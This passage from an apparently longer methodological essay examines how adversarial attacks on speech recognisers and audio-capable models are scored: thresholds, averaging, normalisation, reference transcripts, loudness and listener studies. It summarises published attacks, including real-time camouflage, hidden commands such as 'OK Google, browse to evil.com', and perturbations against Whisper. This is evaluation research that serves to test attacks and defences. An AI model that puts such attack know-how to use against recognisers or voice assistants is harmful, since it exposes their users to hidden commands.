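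Their choice of 0.5 is harder to defend. The paper includes no test of whether readers can still understand transcripts above the threshold, and it is easy to find examples on the wrong side of it. Take the 19 characters of "open the front door" as the reference:

| Output transcript | Added characters | Character error rate | Success at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| do not open the front door | 7 | 37% | no |
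| please open the front door for the guests | 22 | 116% | yes |

An error threshold can count an attack as a failure when the output reverses the command, and as a success when the output keeps the command's meaning. The threshold probably works better for garbled text, in which most of the original letters are missing or wrong, than for text with additions.

Neekhara and colleagues also report the average character error rate, which does not always rise with the success rate. Their quietest perturbation succeeded on 56.13 percent of test recordings with the recogniser DeepSpeech, with an average character error rate of 0.64. Their loudest, tested on a different recogniser based on WaveNet, succeeded on 63.28 percent, with an average of 0.60. This can happen because the success rate depends only on whether each transcript's error rate passes the threshold, while the average depends on how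 large each error rate is.

### Success at every threshold

Suppose an attack raises the word error rates of five recordings by 0, 5, 20, 60 and 300 percentage points. The success rate depends on the smallest rise that counts:

| Smallest rise that counts | Successful recordings | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| any rise | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 10 points | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 50 points | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 100 points | 1 of 5 | 20% |

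The mean rise is 77 points, which is higher than the rise for four of the five recordings. If the largest rise were 100 points instead of 300, the mean would fall to 37, but every success rate in the table would stay the same. Depending on the threshold, an author could truthfully report this attack as 80 percent or 20 percent successful, so the threshold has to appear beside the result.

It is also possible to report all the thresholds at once. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues calculate

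$$\text{ASR@}\tau = \frac{\text{recordings whose word error rate rises by at least } \tau}{\text{all recordings}}$$

and plot it as a curve that falls as $\tau$ grows. The curve shows how the damage is spread over the recordings. It crosses 50 percent at the median rise, and if no transcript improves under attack, the area under it equals the mean rise. For the five recordings, the area is

$$5 \times 0.8 + 15 \times 0.6 + 40 \times 0.4 + 240 \times 0.2 = 77.$$

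The last term contributes 48 of the 77 points, all from the recording with a rise of 300. The curve therefore shows how much of the mean comes from a long tail.

Their attack, Semantic Gambit, listens to the first few seconds of speech and then adds a three-second perturbation to what follows. A neural network generates the perturbation, and Xie and colleagues trained versions of it on LibriSpeech and on Common Voice. They tested each version on both collections. Some of the results were:

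| Test recordings | Training recordings | Seconds heard first | Median rise | Success at 10 points | Success at 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | LibriSpeech | 1 | 33 points | 76.5% | 14.6% |
| LibriSpeech | LibriSpeech | 4 | 16 points | 60.6% | 1.5% |
| Common Voice | LibriSpeech | 4 | 158 points | 94.0% | 76.3% |
| Common Voice | Common Voice | 4 | 94 points | 95.0% | 48.5% |

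In the last two rows, which version does better depends on the threshold. At 10 points, the version trained on Common Voice has a success rate one percentage point higher. At 100 points, the version trained on LibriSpeech leads by nearly 28 percentage points, or about 1,300 of the 4,697 recordings. Both versions damage almost every transcript, but the one trained on LibriSpeech causes severe damage much more often, which the 10-point threshold alone would not show.

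The curves also have different shapes for the two collections. On LibriSpeech, they drop steeply at first and then have a long tail, so the damage ranges from slight to severe. On Common Voice, they stay above 80 percent until the threshold reaches about 50 points. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the recogniser's word error rate without an attack, which is about 2 percent on LibriSpeech and 26 percent on Common Voice.

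The published values only partly support the paper's claim that the LibriSpeech results for the two training collections overlap at every threshold when the attack receives two or three seconds of audio first. With three seconds, the values agree closely. With two seconds, the success rates are similar at 100 points (8.4 and 9.5 percent), but at 10 points the rate is 77.0 percent for the version trained on LibriSpeech and 66.5 percent for the other. The version trained on LibriSpeech therefore causes moderate damage more often, although both cause severe damage about equally often.

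### Sentence length and low thresholds

A few invented words can give a short recording a very high error rate. Xie and colleagues argue that a threshold of 10 points avoids this problem, because the recording still counts as only one success.

Short sentences pass the 10-point threshold more easily than long ones. In a sentence of up to ten words, one additional error raises the rate by at least 10 points, so the threshold is no stricter than counting any rise. A sentence of 11 to 20 words needs two additional errors, and one of 21 to 30 words needs three. The perturbation also lasts three seconds whatever the sentence's length, so it covers a smaller part of a longer sentence.

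The published results fit this. For the version trained and tested on LibriSpeech with two seconds heard first, the success rate at the 10-point threshold was 91.2 percent for sentences of 6 to 15 words and 74.9 percent for longer ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that the recogniser uses the extra context in longer sentences to recover. That may be part of the explanation, but longer sentences also need more errors to pass the threshold, so some difference would be likely even without recovery.

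However, sentence length does not fully explain the difference between the two collections. The same version's success rate on Common Voice was 97.9 percent for sentences of 6 to 15 words and 95.7 percent for longer ones. The gap between the collections is about 7 percentage points for the shorter sentences and 21 for the longer ones. Separate curves for each range of lengths would show whether the same pattern holds at higher thresholds.

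### Matching the threshold to a use

A threshold is hard to justify without saying what the transcript is for. For an audio CAPTCHA, the threshold can be zero, because a program fails if it gets any word wrong. Zero is far too low when the goal is to make the transcript of a recorded conversation unreadable, since a reader can usually cope with one wrong word. When the goal is to hide a call from a keyword search, no threshold on the overall error rate is quite right, because only errors in the keyword matter.

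*SoundBreak* uses a criterion closer to meaning in a test where models describe videos in their own words. A language model judges each description as correct or incorrect, and an attack succeeds if it changes the judgement from correct to incorrect. The same approach could work for transcripts, and it would treat an error in "do not" as more serious than one in "please". It would still involve a threshold, because the judging model has to decide how much error is acceptable, and its instructions should reflect the intended use.

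A fixed threshold such as 50 points can still be a useful convention. If researchers agree on it before an experiment, nobody can choose a value that makes a particular attack look good, and results from different papers become easier to compare. However, the threshold does not mark the point at which a transcript becomes useless.

Plotting the success rate at every threshold often makes it unnecessary to choose one. If one attack's curve is above another's throughout, on the same recordings, it succeeds on more of them at any threshold. When the curves cross, as they do for the two versions of Semantic Gambit on Common Voice, which attack is better depends on whether the attacker needs slight damage to as many transcripts as possible or severe damage to most of them.

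## How averaging, text clean-up and the choice of reference change the result

The case for the standard word error rate depends partly on comparing results between papers, but such comparisons can be badly misleading, as two papers on hiding live speech from recognisers show. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2022) describes an attack that listens to two seconds of speech and then plays a quiet sound designed to disrupt whatever the speaker says next. Its word error rate was 80.2 percent. When Xie and colleagues rebuilt this attack to compare it with their own, Semantic Gambit, the older attack reached at most 12.23 percent and the new one 35.63 percent. Comparing only the best result in each paper would make the older attack seem more than twice as strong as the new one, but in the side-by-side test it was about a third as strong.

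Most of this difference probably comes from the experiments themselves. Chiquier and colleagues designed their attack against DeepSpeech, which had a word error rate of 11.3 percent on clean audio, while Xie and colleagues used Wav2Vec 2.0, which had a rate of about 2 percent. When Chiquier and colleagues tried their attack on a Wav2Vec2 model without adapting it, it reached only 28.0 percent. The two groups also limited the loudness of the perturbation in different ways. But scoring can cause large differences too, even for the same transcripts.

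### Averaging over recordings

There are two common ways to turn the results for many recordings into one number. Let $e_i$ be the number of errors in recording $i$, $N_i$ the number of words in its reference, and $n$ the number of recordings. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) gives both formulas:

$$\text{pooled rate} = \frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i N_i}, \qquad \text{mean of clips} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{e_i}{N_i}$$

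The pooled rate weights every reference word equally, while the mean of per-clip rates weights every recording equally. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025) treats the pooled rate as the standard definition, but many papers report only an "average word error rate", which could mean either.

Suppose a test has only two recordings. For the short one, the recogniser outputs ten wrong words:

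| Recording | Reference words | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 2 | 10 | 500% |
| long | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| mean of clips | | | 255% |
| pooled | 22 | 12 | 54.5% |

The mean of clips is nearly five times the pooled rate. The size of the gap depends on how error rates vary with length. If $r_i = e_i/N_i$ is the rate for each recording and $\bar{N}$ the average number of reference words,

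$$\text{mean of clips} - \text{pooled rate} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(N_i, r_i)}{\bar{N}}$$

When longer recordings tend to have lower error rates, the covariance between length and error rate is negative, and the mean of the per-clip error rates is higher than the pooled rate. If error rate is unrelated to length, the two averages are equal.

For Semantic Gambit at its strongest setting, the pooled word error rate was 35.63 percent and the mean of the per-clip rates was 49.6 percent. The three-second perturbation covers a larger share of a short sentence, and the median word error rate was 93.3 percent for sentences of 6 to 15 words but 27.2 percent for longer ones. On clean audio, the two averages were almost the same, at 2.05 and 2.16 percent, so subtracting the clean rate would not have removed the gap.

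Chance does not explain the gap between the mean of the clips' word error rates and the pooled rate. *Hearing the Unspoken* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 47.3 to 51.9 percent for the mean, far above the pooled rate. The pooled rate needs its own interval, which one can get by repeatedly drawing recordings at random, with replacement, and dividing their total errors by their total words each time.

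The choice of average hardly affects comparisons within the paper. Semantic Gambit's rate is 2.9 times that of the rebuilt older attack by the pooled rate and 3.0 times by the mean of clips. In each of the twelve combinations of listening time and delay, the two averages also rank the three attacks (Semantic Gambit, a version of it without text predictions, and the older attack) in the same order. But comparing the mean of clips for Semantic Gambit with the pooled rate for the older attack would give a factor of 4.1.

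The better average depends on the use. For a large archive of calls, the pooled rate gives the number of errors per spoken word. For a voice assistant that handles one command at a time, the mean of the clips' rates seems more suitable, because a two-word command can matter as much as a long one. Very long outputs still affect the pooled rate. In the example above, the two-word recording accounts for 10 of the 12 pooled errors. Capping each recording's rate limits this influence but has the drawback described earlier.

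### Speech the attack leaves alone

If an attack disturbs only part of a recording, the undisturbed words lower its score. Let $s$ be the share of reference words in the disturbed part. The rate for the whole recording is then

$$\text{WER} = s \cdot \text{WER}_{\text{inside}} + (1 - s) \cdot \text{WER}_{\text{outside}}$$

Suppose an attack makes the recogniser replace all ten words in a three-second window and leaves the rest alone. The word error rate is 83 percent for a 12-word recording and 25 percent for a 40-word recording, although the attack worked equally well in both.

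*Hearing the Unspoken* reports separate error rates for the disturbed window, but only for tests in which the researchers designed the perturbation against one recogniser and tried it on another. These are some of the results for perturbations designed against Wav2Vec 2.0 and tested on HuBERT, a similar recogniser:

| Seconds heard first | Delay (seconds) | Shortest recording allowed | Whole recordings, pooled rate | Disturbed window, median rate |
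|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 s | 19.05% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 6 s | 10.76% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 8 s | 10.61% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 7 s | 9.14% | 14.3% |

The second and third rows have nearly the same rate for whole recordings, but the median inside the window is 30 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. Dilution is a likely reason, because the third row uses only recordings of at least eight seconds. The comparison is rough, though, because the columns use different kinds of average and a three-second window contains so few words that a single error can change its rate by ten points or more.

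Dilution also complicates the paper's finding that the attack weakens when it listens for longer. With no delay, Semantic Gambit's pooled rate on Wav2Vec 2.0 fell from 35.63 percent after one second of listening to 20.57 percent after four. The rate for a fixed perturbation that uses no information about the speech fell from 17.37 to 10.05 percent, the same relative drop of 42 percent. The recordings in the four-second test are longer, so a three-second attack window covers less of each one, and some decline is likely for any such attack. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings differ. Dilution cannot explain the whole result, because the rate for the version of Semantic Gambit without text predictions rose from 15.15 to 19.85 percent.

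Four attacks designed against other recognisers left Whisper small's word error rate over whole recordings within about 1.5 percentage points of its 4 percent rate on clean audio. Averaging over a whole recording can hide serious damage inside the window, but the median error rate there was zero for every attack and setting. In most recordings, then, the attacks caused no errors even inside the window.

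The word error rate inside the disturbed window is more relevant than the rate for the whole recording when an attacker wants to hide one sentence in a long call. The whole-recording rate is more relevant if the attacker wants to make the entire call unreadable. Reporting both is best, since a disturbance can also cause errors outside the window when the recogniser uses context.

### Words or characters

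Chiquier and colleagues state that their attack disrupts DeepSpeech 3.9 times as much as the baselines by word error rate and 6.6 times as much by character error rate. Both factors compare it with projected gradient descent, here calculated from speech the attacker has already heard and applied to what follows:

| Audio | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| clean | 11.3% | 3.6% |
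| projected gradient descent | 20.5% | 7.8% |
| their attack | 80.2% | 51.4% |

The ratio of the new attack's error rate to that of projected gradient descent is higher for characters than for words because the new attack damages words more thoroughly. Its character error rate is 64 percent of its word error rate, compared with 38 percent for projected gradient descent, whose errors are more often small misspellings.

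*Compensating Removed Frequency Components* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2023) shows how word error rate and character error rate differ, using the spoken word "word" as an example. If the recogniser outputs "wood" or "mode", the word error rate is 100 percent in both cases. The character error rate is 25 percent for "wood", which differs by one letter, and 75 percent for "mode", which differs by three.

The camouflage paper calculates both factors without subtracting the errors on clean audio. After subtracting them, the new attack adds 68.9 points to the word error rate and projected gradient descent adds 9.2, a factor of 7.5. For characters, the factor is 11.4. The same table can therefore give factors from 3.9 to 11.4. In percentage points, however, the new attack's lead is larger for words (59.7) than for characters (43.6).

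Counting errors in characters instead of words can change which of two attacks looks stronger. Chiquier and colleagues repeated the test on DeepSpeech with a language model, which steers the output towards real words. Random noise at more than six times the amplitude of their attack produced a word error rate of 17.9 percent, slightly above the 17.2 percent for projected gradient descent. But the character error rate was 4.1 percent for the noise and 6.8 percent for projected gradient descent.

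The language model also raised the word error rate of the paper's own attack from 80.2 to 87.6 percent. The paper reports that the language model split invented words into two real ones, which adds insertions. The paper describes a similar trend for characters, but the character error rate fell from 51.4 to 49.0 percent, so the direction of the effect depends on whether errors are counted in words or characters.

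Wang and colleagues tested a defence against the attack of Abdullah and colleagues that removes weak components of the sound. They measured the share of the added errors that the defence removes:

$$\text{share removed} = \frac{\text{WER}_{\text{attacked}} - \text{WER}_{\text{defended}}}{\text{WER}_{\text{attacked}} - \text{WER}_{\text{clean}}}$$

On VCTK, a collection of English speech in many accents, the defence lowered the word error rate from 89.7 to 57.1 percent. This cut the total rate by 36 percent, but it removed 79.5 percent of the errors the attack added, because the rate on clean audio was already 48.7 percent. The same calculation with character errors gives 87.9 percent, the figure in the paper's abstract. On TIMIT, another speech collection, the result was higher for words (74.5 percent) than for characters (71.3 percent). Reporting both units leaves less room for choosing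 the more favourable one.

Neither unit captures meaning, but character scoring is better suited to judging how much of a garbled transcript a person could still read.

### Case, punctuation and numbers

Most researchers clean up both texts before counting errors so that differences in style do not count as mistakes. LibriSpeech transcripts, for example, are in capitals without punctuation. If the reference is "OPEN THE FRONT DOOR" and Whisper outputs "Open the front door.", comparing the raw texts gives four errors in four words, a word error rate of 100 percent. An attack that made Whisper output nothing would also give 100 percent, so its measured effect would be zero.

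Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions*, tested eleven transcription services, mainly on university lectures, and show how much the clean-up matters. The average word error rate for the same transcripts was:

| Clean-up | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| none | 21.83% |
| convert to lower case | 18.15% |
| remove punctuation | 15.48% |
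| both | 11.29% |
| extended version of Whisper's clean-up program | 10.16% |

More than half of the raw error rate came from differences in style. Lowercasing the text and removing punctuation together reduce the rate by 10.54 points, slightly more than the 10.03-point sum of their separate effects, because a word such as "Door." matches "door" only after both steps.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper and its text normaliser. For English, the normaliser converts text to lower case, removes most punctuation, expands contractions, changes British spellings to American ones and writes numbers as digits. On several test collections, it lowered word error rates by up to 50 percent, usually because of a quirk in the reference transcripts, such as a space inside contractions.

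Radford and colleagues built the normaliser by looking for harmless differences that counted as errors for Whisper, and they warn that it may fit Whisper's writing style too closely. An attack study that uses it to compare Whisper with other recognisers could therefore make Whisper look more robust than it is.

Normalising numbers can give a correct transcript a very high error rate, as examples in *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (Kacprzak and Fraś, 2026) show. If the reference is "One hundred, two, one, one." and the recogniser writes "100, 2, 1, 1.", the normaliser turns the reference into the single number "10211" and the output into "100 2 one one". That counts as four errors for one reference word, or 400 percent. A reader who saw only this score might suspect that the recogniser had got stuck in a loop or invented text.

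Number formats also change the length of the reference. "Nineteen eighty-four" counts as three words after clean-up, but "1984" counts as one, so using digits makes every other error in the sentence add more to the word error rate. The effect varies by language, since the same number spelled out is one word in German and six in French.

Text clean-up can change which system looks better. Kacprzak and Fraś compared Whisper with a version that they prompted to write numbers as words. On English parliamentary speech with spelled-out references, the prompted version had the lower error rate, 8.38 percent against 8.46. When they converted the numbers in both texts to digits, ordinary Whisper did better, at 7.87 percent against 8.36. This second gap, about 0.5 points, is small beside an attack that adds 30 points, but it is as large as the average effect of the four attacks on Whisper small, which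 added only about 0.3 to 0.5 points. For such small effects, the clean and attacked transcripts need exactly the same clean-up.

### When clean-up hides real errors

Clean-up can also delete errors that matter. The normaliser removes any text in brackets, so if an attack made the recogniser add a long bracketed note to a correct transcript, the word error rate would still be 0 percent. In some uses, the format is part of the task. *Preference-ASR* (2026) tests whether recognisers follow instructions about style. If a user asks for dates in digits and the recogniser correctly writes "22nd", a normaliser that spells out numbers can cause this correct answer to be counted as an error. *Preference-ASR* switches off the normalisation steps that conflict with the instruction.

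The problems are more serious in languages other than English, for which the Whisper normaliser has only a basic version. It replaces characters that Unicode, the standard for encoding text, classes as marks with spaces. In Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam, these include vowel signs, so the program breaks words into pieces. Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization?*, scored Whisper small on the same recordings with and without it:

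| Language | Raw word error rate | After clean-up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.9% | 65.0% | 21.9 points |
| Tamil | 93.3% | 51.8% | 41.5 points |
| Malayalam | 287.4% | 135.2% | 152.2 points |

For English and Finnish, the differences were only 5.1 and 3.2 points. Manohar and colleagues conclude that the program makes Whisper look better than it is in the Indian languages, because splitting words increases the reference's word count. A word with one wrong sign also becomes several fragments, most of which may match. Word error rate then behaves more like character error rate, and an attack that damages one sign in every word would look much weaker than on the raw text.

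Separate clean-up rules for each language avoid some of this. *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* (2026) removes accents and punctuation from Arabic-script languages but only punctuation and native digits from Indian ones. It separately measures whether the recogniser uses the right alphabet, and does this on the raw output because clean-up could change the result.

Spelling variants and compound words need more than general rules. *Unsupervised Language-agnostic WER Standardization* (Guha, Ambavat and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that finds equivalent spellings automatically. It reduced word error rate by an average of 13.28 percent in four languages, and human judges found the new scores highly consistent with how good the transcripts seemed. For attack studies, it would be safer to finalize the list of equivalents before running the attack, so that the system cannot treat the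 attacker's changes as variant spellings.

Exact match also depends on text clean-up. Liu and colleagues use "OK Google, browse to evil.com" as one of their targets. An output without the comma fails an exact match on the raw text but passes once the scorer removes punctuation. An output that begins with "Okay" passes only if the scorer also treats "OK" and "Okay" as the same word, although an assistant would probably respond to either.

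### The true transcript or the recogniser's own

An untargeted attack study can measure errors against the words actually spoken or against what the recogniser wrote for the clean audio. Suppose the speaker says "open the front door" and the recogniser writes "open a front door" without an attack:

| Output under attack | Error rate against the true transcript | Error rate against the clean output |
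|---|---|---|
| open a front door | 25% | 0% |
| open the front door | 0% | 25% |
| open a front floor | 50% | 25% |
| (nothing) | 100% | 100% |

Scoring against the true transcript measures how wrong the result is, while scoring against the system's output on the clean audio measures how much the attack changed it. In the second row, the perturbation happens to correct a mistake, and that correction counts as an error when the clean output is the reference.

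The difference between the two scores has a limit. Let $T$ be the true transcript, $C$ the clean output and $A$ the output under attack, and let $d$ be the smallest number of errors between two texts. One can always turn $A$ into $T$ by first turning it into $C$, so $d(A,T)$ is at most $d(A,C) + d(C,T)$. The same argument works with $C$ and $T$ exchanged, which gives

$$|d(A,T) - d(A,C)| \le d(C,T)$$

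The choice of reference makes almost no difference for an accurate recogniser but can matter a great deal for a poor one. If the clean outputs and the true transcripts have about the same number of words, the pooled error rates measured against each can differ by no more than the clean error rate. For Wav2Vec 2.0, the clean error rate is about 2% on LibriSpeech and 26% on Common Voice.

Liu and colleagues call the reference for their untargeted attack the "ground truth" in the text, but a table caption refers to "benign" transcriptions, which they define elsewhere as the recogniser's output on clean audio. They used LibriSpeech, where Radford and colleagues report a word error rate of 6.7 percent for the smallest Whisper model, so the ambiguity could change that model's result of about 100 percent by roughly seven points at most. The difference would be larger on recordings that are harder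 to transcribe.

*Hearing the Unspoken* is also inconsistent about the reference. Its formula for the attacker's goal uses the clean output as the reference, but its results include a word error rate of 2.05 percent on clean audio. Measured against itself, the clean output would have a rate of zero, so the results must use the true transcript as the reference.

Using the recogniser's transcript of the clean audio as the reference means nobody has to transcribe the speech by hand. The reference and the transcript of the attacked audio also usually share the same style for numbers and punctuation, because both come from the same recogniser. But this method can hide poor recognition of the clean audio. If the clean transcript is already useless, an attack that replaces it with different nonsense still gets a high score.

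When researchers publish the raw transcripts, readers can recalculate the score with a different average, clean-up or reference. *Script collapse in multilingual ASR* includes the output for every recording in its supplementary material. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* could not include new statistical tests on some earlier results because the reports gave only the scores.

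## What the scores show about the strength of an attack

An attacker can raise the error rate by making the perturbation louder, choosing an easier target, searching for longer or attacking a recogniser whose inner workings they know. So even when two studies score their attacks with the same formula, reference, average and text clean-up, a higher error rate shows a stronger attack only if these conditions are equal, or if the attack with the higher rate had the harder ones. Wong and Shen call the attack with the higher error rate the stronger one, and *Beyond Waveform Robustness* also treats a higher word or character error rate as the sign of a more effective attack. This usually makes sense within a single experiment, because every attack faces the same recordings and the same recogniser, but it often doesn't between experiments.

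### Louder perturbations

In *SoundBreak*, the researchers designed seven perturbations to confuse VideoLLAMA2, a model that answers questions about videos with sound. Each targets a different part of the model. They then added these perturbations to LibriSpeech recordings and transcribed the altered recordings with Whisper large-v2. They measured how loud the perturbations were relative to the speech with a scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio, which ignores differences in overall volume. At 0 decibels the perturbation has as much energy as the speech, and below 0 it has more.

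| What the perturbation aims at | Rise in Whisper's word error rate | Signal-to-noise ratio | Correct answers spoiled on VideoLLAMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| probability of the right answer | 97.2 points | −11.48 dB | 10.3% |
| audio encoder | 95.9 points | −1.77 dB | 89.1% |
| all six aims combined | 49.1 points | −6.23 dB | 96.0% |
| attention to the video | 10.0 points | −1.02 dB | 18.7% |
| random attention | 6.2 points | 0.05 dB | 17.2% |
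| attention to the audio | 4.7 points | 0.33 dB | 56.2% |
| internal states of all layers | 3.6 points | 0.56 dB | 15.1% |

The first attack's error rate is only 1.3 points better than the second's, but its perturbation has about 14 times the energy of the speech, compared with 1.5 times for the second. Most attackers would prefer the second, although its perturbation is also loud.

*SoundBreak* concludes that speech recognisers respond mainly to the size of the distortion, but the table only partly supports this. The combined attack is about 4.5 decibels louder than the encoder attack but adds only half as many errors. The attack on attention to the video is less than one decibel quieter than the encoder attack but adds only about a tenth as many. The design of the sound clearly matters too. The study reports no test with ordinary noise at these levels, which would show how many errors loudness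 alone causes.

The same trade-off exists within a single attack. Schönherr and colleagues measured how far their perturbation exceeded the estimated threshold of hearing, averaged over all times and frequencies, with inaudible parts counted as zero. On speech, this audible excess was 10.11 decibels without a limit and 3.05 under the strictest limit. It did not fall to zero, partly because a change at one frequency also affects neighboring frequencies. As the perturbation became less audible, the attack became less reliable, and the error rate against the target rose from about 2 to 138 percent. No single pair of these numbers measures the attack's strength. If another attack were more reliable but easier to hear, neither would be stronger overall.

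One of the researchers' changes clearly improved the attack. To hide a sentence in a recording, the attack has to decide which moment of the recording will carry each sound. The researchers first spread the sounds evenly, but later used Kaldi's own software to find the best timing. At the same audibility setting, this lowered the error rate against the target from 64.29 to 36.43 percent and the audible excess from 7.04 to 5.49 decibels. Because both measures improved, this comparison doesn't require weighing errors against audibility.

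### What listeners notice

Two perturbations with the same signal-to-noise ratio can still differ in how easy they are to hear. The ratio compares total energies, but people hear some frequencies better than others, and a loud sound can hide a softer one close to it in frequency. Schönherr and colleagues report a ratio of 21.76 decibels for a moderate audibility limit and 19.38 for the strictest one. By energy, then, the strictest limit gave the louder perturbation. By the threshold of hearing it gave the less audible one. (The comparison is not exact, since the ratios cover successful attacks only.)

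Liu and colleagues shaped their attack sounds to resemble a phone notification or a car horn. They treated a higher ratio of the original sound to the attacker's changes as a sign that an attack was harder to notice, but their listening study gives no reason to use that ratio in place of listeners. The sounds made for Whisper turbo had the highest ratio, 25.1 decibels, but listeners gave them the lowest rating for naturalness, 2.4 out of 5. The sounds made for Whisper base had a ratio of 12.6 decibels and a rating of 2.9. Listeners rated genuine everyday sounds 4.1. Individual ratings varied so much that the order of the two attacks may be due to chance.

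Listening tests can separate attacks that have identical success rates. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, the researchers took 100 recordings and attacked each one twice with the same target sentence, once with their own method and once with Carlini and Wagner's. Both methods succeeded every time. The researchers then recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed simple check questions, and gave each person one of three tests:

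| Question | Unaltered audio | Attack by Qin and colleagues | Attack by Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of these two is more natural? (chose the original) | | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two recordings identical? (yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

The first question is closest to a real attack, since a victim would not have the original for comparison. On that question, the newer attack was statistically indistinguishable from clean audio. When people heard both versions, though, they picked the original 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the attack was not completely inaudible.

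The attack was much easier to hear when it had to work despite simulated room echoes. Everyone heard noise in the first version of these recordings. The researchers then made the perturbation less audible, which also lowered the success rate, but 83 percent still heard noise. The name "imperceptible and robust" therefore overstates what this version achieves.

These percentages also depend on the test. In the second round, only 6 percent of answers reported noise in clean recordings, down from 19 percent in the first. Qin and colleagues suggest that the obviously noisy examples made the clean ones seem cleaner. If so, listening scores are no easier to compare across studies than word error rates are.

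Other researchers ask people to write down what they hear, which tests something different. In a study by Schönherr and colleagues, listeners understood the attacked recordings as well as the originals and did not notice the hidden sentences. They wore headphones in a soundproofed room and could replay each recording as often as they liked. Each also heard three recordings of the perturbation alone, and nobody recognised any speech in them. This is good evidence that people near the loudspeaker would not overhear the command.

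People can understand a speaker perfectly well and still notice that something is wrong with the recording. In a second test, 27 listeners rated the sound quality of originals and attacked versions side by side, and they normally rated the originals higher. Both tests used only attacks that had succeeded within 500 steps. Harder combinations of recording and target might need a more audible perturbation.

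*Beyond Waveform Robustness* reports a word error rate on attacked recordings of 5.47 percent for ten human volunteers and 75.43 percent for Whisper small. The volunteers judged 86 percent of the pairs of clean and attacked recordings indistinguishable. The paper gives no human error rate for the clean recordings, so how much of the 5.47 percent comes from the attack is unknown. This hardly matters when the gap between people and recogniser is 70 points. It would matter for an attack that people found harder to understand, because causing transcription errors is less of an achievement if the speech is also unclear to a person.

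### Noise controls and equal conditions

*Hearing the Unspoken* keeps more conditions equal than most attack studies. In each comparison, all attacks use the same recordings, three-second window and signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. White noise at that level changed the word error rate by no more than 0.2 points, so the 35.63 percent that Semantic Gambit reached at its strongest setting comes from the design of the perturbation, not its loudness. The result might have been different at 5 decibels, where random noise did almost as well as the proposed attack in the Fourier attack study described earlier.

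The attacks were tested under matching conditions, so their scores can be compared. With no delay, the average word error rate was 13.8 percent for a fixed perturbation, 15.6 percent for a version that uses only the speech, and 27.9 percent for the full attack, which also uses a language model to predict the next words. However, the study involved no listeners, so it is not known whether the three sounds are equally noticeable at 20 decibels.

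The comparison with projected gradient descent is harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues gave this attack the whole recording and the true transcript, and intended its score as an upper bound. But it reached only 17.01 percent at the setting where Semantic Gambit reached 35.63 percent. They take this as evidence that the predicted words make up for the speech Semantic Gambit has not yet received.

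A simpler explanation is that the gradient search did not work very well. An attacker who knows the entire recording could, under the same limits, play the same sound that Semantic Gambit produced, so the best sound available to that attacker must do at least as much damage. The 17.01 percent is the result of one search, and a better search with the same information would have raised it. Any low score under attack may mean either that the recogniser is robust or that the attacker did not search well enough.

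Differences of a few points can also come from the attack's training. After one second of listening, Semantic Gambit scored 16.26 percent with a half-second delay and 18.89 percent with a full second, although a longer delay should make the task harder. Three alternative designs of its network show similar jumps. All three beat the final design at the half-second delay, with scores from 20.62 to 25.85 percent, but scored below it with no delay. Xie and colleagues attribute this to instability in training. Repeating the training several times would show how large a difference must be before it can be attributed to the design.

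Playing a recording through a loudspeaker also causes errors, so a test of an over-the-air attack needs clean audio played the same way as a control. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* includes this control. The researchers played 100 sentences by three speakers indoors, recorded them with smartphones and had the recogniser transcribe the recordings. The word error rate was 7.45 percent for clean audio and 78.23 percent for attacked audio, so playback explains very few of the errors in the attacked audio.

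This attack changes the speech itself rather than adding a sound to it. It converts the speech into a set of features, changes those and rebuilds the recording with a vocoder, a program that turns such features back into sound. The rebuilding is another possible source of errors, because it might confuse a recogniser even without an attack. In a digital test, the researchers switched off the part of the search that tries to cause errors, and the word error rate was 6.6 percent, compared with 4.75 percent for untouched audio, so the rebuilding does little harm by itself. Playing these rebuilt recordings over the air would have tested the effects of rebuilding and playback together.

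Controls can also reveal mistakes. In the study's Chinese results, a recogniser protected by the AudioPure defence has a character error rate of 27.67 percent on clean audio but only 5.96 percent under the attack that Raina and colleagues designed to silence Whisper. An attack is unlikely to remove almost four fifths of the errors, so one of the two numbers is probably wrong. Without the clean result, the 5.96 percent would look like evidence that the defence worked.

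Over-the-air scores also depend on where the attack is tested. Liu and colleagues put their loudspeaker 20 centimetres from the victim's laptop in indoor tests of inserted phrases, and 10 centimetres away in tests of replacing the whole transcript. In a car, their inserted phrases appeared in the transcript of one Omnilingual model in every attempt with the engine off, but in 76.7 percent of attempts on the road. With 30 attempts in each condition, the exact size of the drop is uncertain. These rates are weak evidence of how well the attack would work from across a room.

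Some attacks are too different to compare under a common loudness limit. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* compares attacks that add a quiet sound throughout the speech, an attack that puts a short sound in front of it, and its own attack, which rebuilds the recording. For each attack, the researchers rejected every setting that scored below 2.5 on any of three programs that estimate speech quality, then chose the most damaging setting left. This is a sensible compromise, but one attack could still be just above the minimum quality and another far above it. The paper's own attack scored between 2.95 and 3.59, so its results did not come from lowering the quality to the minimum.

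### Target length and search time

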